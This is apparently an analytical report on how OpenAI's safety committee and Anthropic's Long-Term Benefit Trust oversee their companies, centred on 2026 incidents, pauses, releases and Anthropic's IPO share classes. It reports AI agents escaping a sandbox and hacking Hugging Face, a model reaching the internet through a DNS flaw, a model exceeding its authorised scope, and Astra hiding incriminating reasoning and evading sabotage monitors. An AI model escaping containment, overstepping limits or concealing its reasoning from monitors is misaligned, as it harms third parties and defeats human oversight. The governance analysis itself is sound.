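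Some of the staff who will spend this money come from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, leads the resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, a former vice-president, runs work with civil society, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). They know the technology well, but they may be slow to fund research that exposes problems in their former employer's models. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company.

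Grants are also a poor measure of whether the nonprofit is doing its job. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that an "equally important piece" was whether OpenAI's product served humanity as its founders had envisioned. Funding grants can conflict with that aim. If the Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion and delaying a model reduced their value by 1 per cent, it would lose $1.67 billion, which is more than it has promised to give away in a year. SSC members are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on a delay. But the Foundation is a shareholder, and a director could easily convince herself that money for curing diseases is part of the mission. The warrant adds to this temptation because it pays nothing unless the share price rises enormously.

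Few companies have ever needed as much outside money as OpenAI still does. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In December it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

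A public offering would give OpenAI another source of capital. The company had filed confidentially for one by July 2026, although its advisers were considering a delay until 2027, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's Class N rights when the company lists its shares, but Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the SSC's contract will survive.

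Listing OpenAI on a national exchange would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. While the company is private, they need a 2 per cent stake, which would be worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once it is listed, they would need only $2 million of shares. Investors who care about the mission and investors who think the directors care about it too much could both use that right. The second group would have a weaker case over a decision to halt an unsafe model, because directors must ignore shareholders' returns when safety is at stake under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

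## OpenAI's safety committee during the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board halt a model's release. The committee had several occasions to use that power in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused some of its training, released its most capable model with restrictions and shelved that model's successor. OpenAI has published much about these decisions but very little about the committee's part in them.

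### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's internal rules for preventing severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and set two capability thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

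Staff test each new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group also reads a report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. Under the framework, the group should keep any further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

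The group only advises OpenAI's leaders, who can approve or reject its recommendations. Stokel-Walker reports that the final decision belongs to Altman, as chief executive, or to a designated alternative. The framework did not name the group's members when OpenAI published it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, although a spokesperson said who led the group.

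The SSC comes after management in the framework. It can review management's decisions and require reports from OpenAI's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A release can go ahead without the committee's approval unless the directors step in. This demands more of part-time directors than a rule requiring their consent would, because a model goes out on schedule if they are busy, slow or badly informed. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that relays TechCrunch's reporting, describes the committee as having the final say on releases, which is true only in the sense that it can overrule management.

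OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, gives the committee a similar role. It says that staff will present material changes to the SSC "for oversight". It also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, but that requirement does not mention the SSC. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks.

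### The committee's members, time and information

The committee had four members when it became independent of management in September 2024, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. They were Zico Kolter, its chair; Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat through the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee at the same time. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so it has five members if nobody else has left. All members except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board.

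All of the committee's members have other commitments. Kolter directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Christiano advises the US government. OpenAI does not publish how often the committee meets or how many hours its members work. Their remit runs from models that could help design weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health. "We're talking about the entire spectrum of safety," Kolter told the Associated Press in an interview carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB.

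The committee seems to receive much better information than the old board did before the launch of ChatGPT. In 2024 it reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that OpenAI released that year. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and on problems that appeared after release, as well as regular contact with the company's safety and security teams.

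But all this information comes from people who work for management. The agreement with California requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any staff had been hired.

The staff the committee relies on have also been changing. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, counts this as the fourth safety-focused team OpenAI had dissolved in about two years. It places the change right before the Hugging Face attack, while the OECD's summary places it afterwards. A reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people work on safety, but part-time directors may find it harder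 to know whom to ask.

### The response to the Hugging Face breach

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For about a week, management did not know what had happened and so could not have told the committee.

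OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

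These accounts attribute the steps to OpenAI as a whole. They do not show when the committee learned of the breach, or whether it required the restrictions, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its safety practices, as Сизов reported.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an improved monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Better monitoring might have prevented the breach. The safety committee could have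 asked management beforehand how quickly OpenAI would notice an escape, without having to design the monitoring itself. The committee's papers would show whether any director asked and what the answer was.

### The training pauses

A separate problem arose in early August, when OpenAI was testing Astra, a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its safety testing, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

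On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. In this kind of training, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks.

Executives explained the pause in public. Altman said it followed from a commitment to intervene when models' capabilities outpaced OpenAI's ability to keep them safe (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). Amelia Glaese, a vice-president, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements and would wait "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

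OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The post uses "we" for every decision and does not mention the SSC, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the directors approved the restart or knew about it in advance.

That omission matters because the restart depended on a difficult interpretation of the rules. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Management could reasonably reply that it had not yet designated Astra as Critical, and that it spent those weeks working out the safeguards the framework requires. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness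 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An independent committee's approval would have been worth more then than at almost any other time, because management was deciding for itself both what the standard should be and when it had met it.

The next pause began after an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the configuration of the domain name system to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. Again, the available accounts don't identify who ended the pause or describe any step the committee took.

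Directors could not have made the first decision in September, and did not need to. Rules that OpenAI described in August expect staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company has since built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The committee's work comes before and after such an emergency, when it can insist first on what should trigger a stop and later on what evidence management needs to start again.

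### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it began providing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations, and ChatGPT's paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most powerful cyber capabilities.

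The evidence on safety was mixed. OpenAI had built tests based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of completing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, tried to break in in 56 per cent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

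A careful director could have accepted the release, because Astra behaved better than Sol and OpenAI had restricted Astra's most dangerous uses, or could have asked for a delay until the monitoring improved. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have weighed these points and made a recommendation to management. OpenAI's two September posts mention neither that recommendation nor the SSC, so they do not show whether the committee approved the release, only reviewed it, or had asked for any of the restrictions.

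### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI discussed holding the model back in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, which describes a process in which the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations and the SSC oversees them.

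This decision looks most like a committee's veto, since OpenAI gave up a planned product for safety reasons. But the general description of the process does not establish whether the advisory group reviewed this model, when the SSC learned of the test results, or whether the SSC asked for the release to stop. Management could have reached the same decision alone, particularly because another model had escaped its restrictions a week earlier.

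### Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC on 9 September, six days after Astra's release began. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In its announcement, the Foundation described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

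In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could soon escape human control permanently and that most people could die as a result. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but cautioned that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model.

Christiano was concerned that AI systems might soon be able to do AI research without people, which could make their capabilities grow extremely fast. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He was also concerned that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

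He did not believe that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He argued that developers could improve matters on their own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk, but he thought governments would also need to coordinate.

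Christiano kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. In that role, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals do not limit what he can examine for the SSC, but the government loses his expertise in testing models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

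### Can part-time directors do this work?

Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that a handful of part-time directors could not realistically do what the agreement with California required of the committee, and *OpenAI Report Card* repeated the criticism a year later. The events of 2026 support it. Between 20 July and 28 September, a diligent committee would have had to examine a break-in at another company, a Critical designation, several pauses, at least one restart, a major release and a cancelled one. Much of the evidence was highly technical, and management controlled nearly all of it.

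The criticism would be weaker if the committee had its own staff. Directors on a listed company's audit committee also work part-time and cannot check every account, but they appoint an outside auditor who reports to them. The SSC could similarly hire a few researchers to choose tests, read the raw results and tell its members which questions to ask. The Foundation can afford this and can also call on the company for support. The directors would still need enough time to act on what they learned.

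OpenAI does not seem to have directly answered the point about part-time directors. The closest it came was a statement by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the committee's work. This addresses the committee's expertise, which has clearly improved, but not the directors' limited hours or lack of their own staff.

### Who was responsible for the pauses?

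OpenAI's pauses could mean that the committee works, that management was being careful, or that outside pressure left management little choice. The public announcements do not help much to distinguish these explanations, because OpenAI would probably have used similar words in each case.

A rough calculation shows why other evidence would be more useful. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the committee caused a pause, a 50 per cent chance that management chose it freely, and a 30 per cent chance that outside pressure was responsible. An announcement that is equally likely in all three cases leaves those figures unchanged. But suppose the committee's minutes then reveal that management wanted to restart training and the directors made it wait. If the outsider thinks such minutes would exist in 60 per cent of cases where the committee was responsible and 5 per cent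 of the others, the chance that it was responsible rises to:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75 per cent

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's management was cautious. The company's framework already required stronger safeguards for Critical models, and the new security standards added significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security. Altman wrote that "caution is warranted" at this stage of AI's development, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. Still, a chief executive has good reason to present a pause as his own idea, even if directors or officials demanded it.

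OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. California's attorney general was investigating by early September, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served formal demands for documents on 14 October. Both dates fall after the August pauses, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so officials may have influenced the company before the public knew they were involved.

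The evidence in the committee's favor is weaker. Kolter testified that it twice formally asked for a delay, which suggests that it is willing to use its powers. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risks. Neither man linked the committee to a particular decision in the summer or autumn of 2026. The available evidence indicates that executives made these decisions, and it does not establish that the committee influenced them.

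The explanations can also overlap. Management might pause a training run because it expects the committee to insist on it, and the directors might insist because they know an attorney general is watching. A committee that never formally objects could therefore be very powerful or powerless. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether management changed its plans because of what the directors said or were likely to say.

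Dated minutes would show when management told the committee about the breach and whether the directors voted on the restart of 28 August. Comparing management's proposals from before and after each meeting would show what the directors changed. The advisory group's recommendations would also help, and they should already exist, because the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. If Altman had rejected the group's advice on Astra, for example, the committee's response would be a good test of its independence.

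OpenAI has also proposed keeping tamper-proof records of its agents' activity, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An investigator could use those records to check whether management had given the committee an accurate account.

OpenAI would have good reasons not to publish all of this. Full minutes could reveal security flaws, and directors might speak less freely if they expected the minutes to become public. OpenAI could avoid most of the harm by giving the complete papers to the attorneys general in confidence and publishing a short yearly list of the committee's meetings, votes and formal requests, without the technical details.

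Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that a model's release is late, but they cannot easily check that a training run has stopped inside a company's data centres. Even a confirmed delay does not show which of the company's directors or executives insisted on it.

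## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic gives a similar job to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has five places for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors but do not have to join the board. Trust-appointed directors first held a majority in 2026, the year Anthropic sold shares to the public. No conflict between the trust and management has become public, so outsiders have not seen what happens when the two disagree.

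### The design of 2023

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and called it an experiment. The company's main argument was that customers, employees and suppliers can negotiate contracts with it, but members of the public whom a dangerous AI model might harm cannot. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a stockholder with a duty to consider the public.

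The trust acts through a special class of shares, Class T. Morley and colleagues explain that these shares would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust would choose a majority within four years. Anthropic chose this gradual schedule because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct the design before the trust became powerful.

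Class T shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. They can then object or talk to the directors they elected, but the notice right does not let them block those actions.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the work, but also one who presses management harder than the other trustees would like. The chief executive has no vote on new trustees, but he can comment on every candidate, and the trustees may later have to judge him.

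Anthropic described the trustees as financially disinterested, but neither its announcement nor its lawyers' account gives the amount they are paid. A trustee who relied on that pay would have a reason not to antagonise the company even if she owned none of its shares.

An agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse requests that would compromise customers' confidential information or be clearly more burdensome than useful. Few stockholders have comparable access, although the trustees are further from the company's daily work than its directors are.

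The designers also worried that they might have made mistakes, so they left three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew, because the designers expected that there would then be less need to experiment and more at stake. Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how secure the trust was.

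### Trustees and directors since 2023

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which both work on global health; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center. Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee.

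The trust then had only three of its intended five trustees until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has since become a trustee, and Shah chairs the trust. These trustees have experience running or advising large institutions, but Christiano was the only one of the original five who led an organisation doing technical research on AI safety, and neither Fontaine nor Bernanke comes from that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

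The trust was also slow to fill its board seats. Under the version written into Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, the trust was due to elect its first director in 2023 at the earliest. Jay Kreps, the co-founder of a software company, became the trust's first appointee in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Trust-appointed directors became a majority in 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

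That was still within the four years Anthropic had allowed itself. The trustees may have delayed because they were searching carefully for qualified people, or because they saw no urgency while they agreed with management. In either case, the trust gave up influence by leaving a seat empty, and directors chosen by the founders and investors ran Anthropic in the meantime.

### The share classes of 2026

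Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on 1 June 2026. Its early plans left the trust with the most power. inter.capital, an investment firm, described the controlling party at that stage as "a mission-focused independent body rather than an individual". According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft of the prospectus contained no special share for the founders, and a later draft added one.

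Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. It sets out five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
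| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, in a single share | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders and other holders of Class A shares elect the remaining three directors. Two are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, who chairs the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, said the company had not yet named the third.

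Anthropic's founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that their stakes are roughly equal. The Class F share gives them a majority of the vote on every general matter that goes to stockholders, and issuing new shares does not dilute that majority.

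Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can direct it. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. A tie is unlikely among seven founders, but if one left, the other six could split three to three, and public investors would then decide the outcome.

The special share protects the trust from outsiders. Under the 2023 design, an investor could in theory have gathered the supermajority of shares needed to strip the trust of its powers, appointed managers who cared only about profit and sold its stake at a higher price. Amazon and Google, which both own large stakes, would have been natural allies. Now neither has a general vote. Their Class N shares gain votes only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and those votes count within the public's 49.9 per cent.

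But the founders' share also makes the trust more dependent on the founders. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees could take part through their Class E shares, which the company hands out almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most Class E shares may therefore be the ones most committed to the mission, but they could still side with the founders in a dispute over what the mission requires.

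A rough calculation shows how far the founders' share could go. Suppose that changing the trust's powers required a fraction *T* of the general votes, and that the Class F share counted towards it. If the founders wanted the change, the fraction of the other votes they needed would be:

(*T* − 0.501) ÷ 0.499

To change the trust, the founders would need about half of the other votes if *T* were 75 per cent, and about 70 per cent of them if it were 85 per cent. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, because they have only 49.9 per cent of the votes.

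The filing allows for the trust's shares passing to someone else. Directors would then still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The report quotes the company as wanting to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But a new holder who did not share the mission could choose directors who gave the purpose as little weight as public benefit corporation law allowed.

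### The controlled-company exemption and the safety committee

Under Nasdaq's rules, a company is "controlled" if one holder or group has most of the votes for its directors. Such a company can skip some of the usual protections for outside shareholders, including a nominating committee of only independent directors. Reuters attributed Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power to elect most of the board. The Legal 500 attributed it to the founders' share, which the company planned to issue just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the first day.

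Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. An executive can therefore help select candidates for the board that supervises her and her brother. This matters less for the trust's four board seats than for the other three, because the trustees have the final say on who fills those four. But trustees who need to find a director quickly may well ask the company for names.

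The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan runs a company that must satisfy regulators that its drugs are safe before it can sell them, which is useful preparation for weighing evidence from tests. Neither man is an AI researcher, so they will rely on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks of a new model. The directors on OpenAI's safety committee also rely on staff, but two of its members could check some of the technical work themselves.

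### How the trust could remove the chief executive

The trustees cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives them power over who sits on the board, which appoints the chief executive. If the trustees suspected that he had hidden the results of an alarming safety test, they would have to act through the board to remove him.

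The trustees would first need evidence. They could use their information agreement to ask for the test results, but the request would go to people who work for Amodei. They might have to make the request precise to learn much, and that could reveal what they suspected. They could instead ask a director to inspect the company's records, or wait for an employee to come forward.

Next, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected. Those directors owe their duties to Anthropic rather than the trust, and must decide for themselves what is good for the company, its stockholders and the public. A director might accept the evidence and still think that removing the chief executive would do more harm than good.

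If all seven directors attended the meeting, four would have to vote to dismiss the chief executive. The Amodeis would presumably oppose the dismissal, and so might the third director whom the founders help to elect. If so, all four trust-appointed directors would have to vote for it.

The trustees could then remove the dissenter and elect a replacement, which would take three of the five if they decide by simple majority. They would need to find someone willing to join a board during a crisis, and any approach to a candidate could leak. Some of the trust's documents also require the trustees to consult the company on certain key matters. If board changes are among them, the consultation could warn management.

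One of the trust's four board seats may have further conditions. thezvi calls it "trickier" than the others, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the filing's statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the directors in these seats. If the trustees could not freely fill that seat, they would control only three of seven votes and would need the support of a director they had not chosen to reach a majority.

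The new majority would also need a chief executive whom Anthropic's researchers would follow. In 2023, OpenAI's directors chose a chief executive without finding out whether she would defend their decision. Anthropic's most obvious internal candidates are the other founders, who have worked with Amodei for years and might refuse the job.

Under this procedure, five trustees and four directors might all know about the plan before the vote, whereas four directors at OpenAI could decide on their own. The larger group would make secrecy difficult, but someone would be more likely to ask for proof or warn that the staff might revolt.

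### What the founders could do next

The founders could not overturn the dismissal by an ordinary stockholder vote, because their shares do not elect the trust's directors. However, they could keep Amodei on the board. Sam Altman had no such protection at OpenAI and lost his board seat along with his job.

Founders can lose their vote over the Class F share if they quit, die, sell too many of their shares or are removed for "cause". Dismissing Amodei might shrink the group to six, depending on the reason the directors gave and whether he left the company. The remaining founders would still control 50.1 per cent of the general votes if four of them agreed.

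If thezvi is right about the prospectus, the founders could also ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. Anthropic's staff might be able to vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had no formal power over its board in 2023 and had to threaten to leave for Microsoft. A successful vote could take away the trustees' power to replace directors, so the trustees would have to win employees' support even if no researcher wanted to resign.

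The founders would start any such contest with a large advantage. All seven are still at Anthropic more than five years after founding it, whereas most of OpenAI's founders have left. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the prospectus presents this as a strength and warns that the departure of senior people could damage the company's culture. Employees see the founders at work every day, but few are likely to know the trustees. The trustees could make themselves better known before any crisis by meeting safety researchers regularly and explaining publicly what they expect of the company.

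The founders' unity also depends on circumstances. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and worked with Altman for years before voting to dismiss him. If three or four of Anthropic's founders shared the trustees' concerns, the staff would have no united leadership to support, and the Class F share might not be available to Amodei's supporters.

### Compute and cash

Anthropic's suppliers have few votes, but the company has committed to pay them a great deal of money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A German report, *Anthropic-IPO*, gave a total of $901 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

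Anthropic's largest known contracts are with companies that also own part of it. It has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller firms, Nscale and Lambda.

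These contracts make restraint more expensive. If the directors stopped a large training run for three months, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the agreed minimum. It could use some of the idle chips for safety research or to serve customers. But during a long pause, it would pay for capacity it did not need and lose customers to other companies' models.

Anthropic has plenty of cash to cover a shorter pause. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, far more than OpenAI's board could draw on in 2023. Its revenue in the previous three months was $16.96 billion. If the directors withheld a model and revenue fell by a quarter for six months, the company would lose about $8.5 billion in revenue, equal to about 6 per cent of that cash.

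Anthropic's finances are less secure over several years. The public offering and a private sale of shares raised another $107.3 billion before costs. Together with the cash Anthropic already had, that covers about half of the $452 billion due by the end of 2030, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors. Customers also have some power over the company, since five of them provided 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

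Anthropic is also better placed than OpenAI was because it buys computing power from several large suppliers. Amazon, for example, could not shut the company down on its own, and would damage a stake worth more than $100 billion if it tried. Suppliers have more power when Anthropic needs additional capacity, because one that disliked a decision by the board could sell its spare capacity to someone else. In the third quarter Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. *Anthropic-IPO* reports that the company gave this purchase as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million.

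Google can do more than that, because it develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. If researchers left after a dismissal, Google could offer them jobs and the chips they already use. It would lose money on its Anthropic shares but strengthen its own laboratory, as Microsoft expected to do when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

When Anthropic went public, seven of its suppliers and partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares. They received Class N shares, which do not carry general voting rights but give the companies a further interest in Anthropic's growth.

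### Staff and public shareholders since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the $83 offer price, and traded at $96.60 later that day.

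Once the listing leaves employees free to sell their shares on an exchange, no single investor can hold up those sales during a dispute the way Thrive Capital did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, and most other holders have to wait up to 180 days.

On the other hand, employees can now see within minutes how much a board decision costs them. Suppose an engineer had $5 million of shares, sold a tenth of them on the first day and had to keep the rest. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the price fell by 20 per cent, she would lose $900,000 on paper before hearing the directors' reasons. Once she could sell everything, she would be less exposed to the board's decisions and have less to lose by leaving.

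Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares in the company to charity, which would leave them with about $30 billion between them at the offer price. The pledge reduces what they personally stand to gain from putting profit ahead of safety, but some temptation remains because a founder may want a higher share price to give more away.

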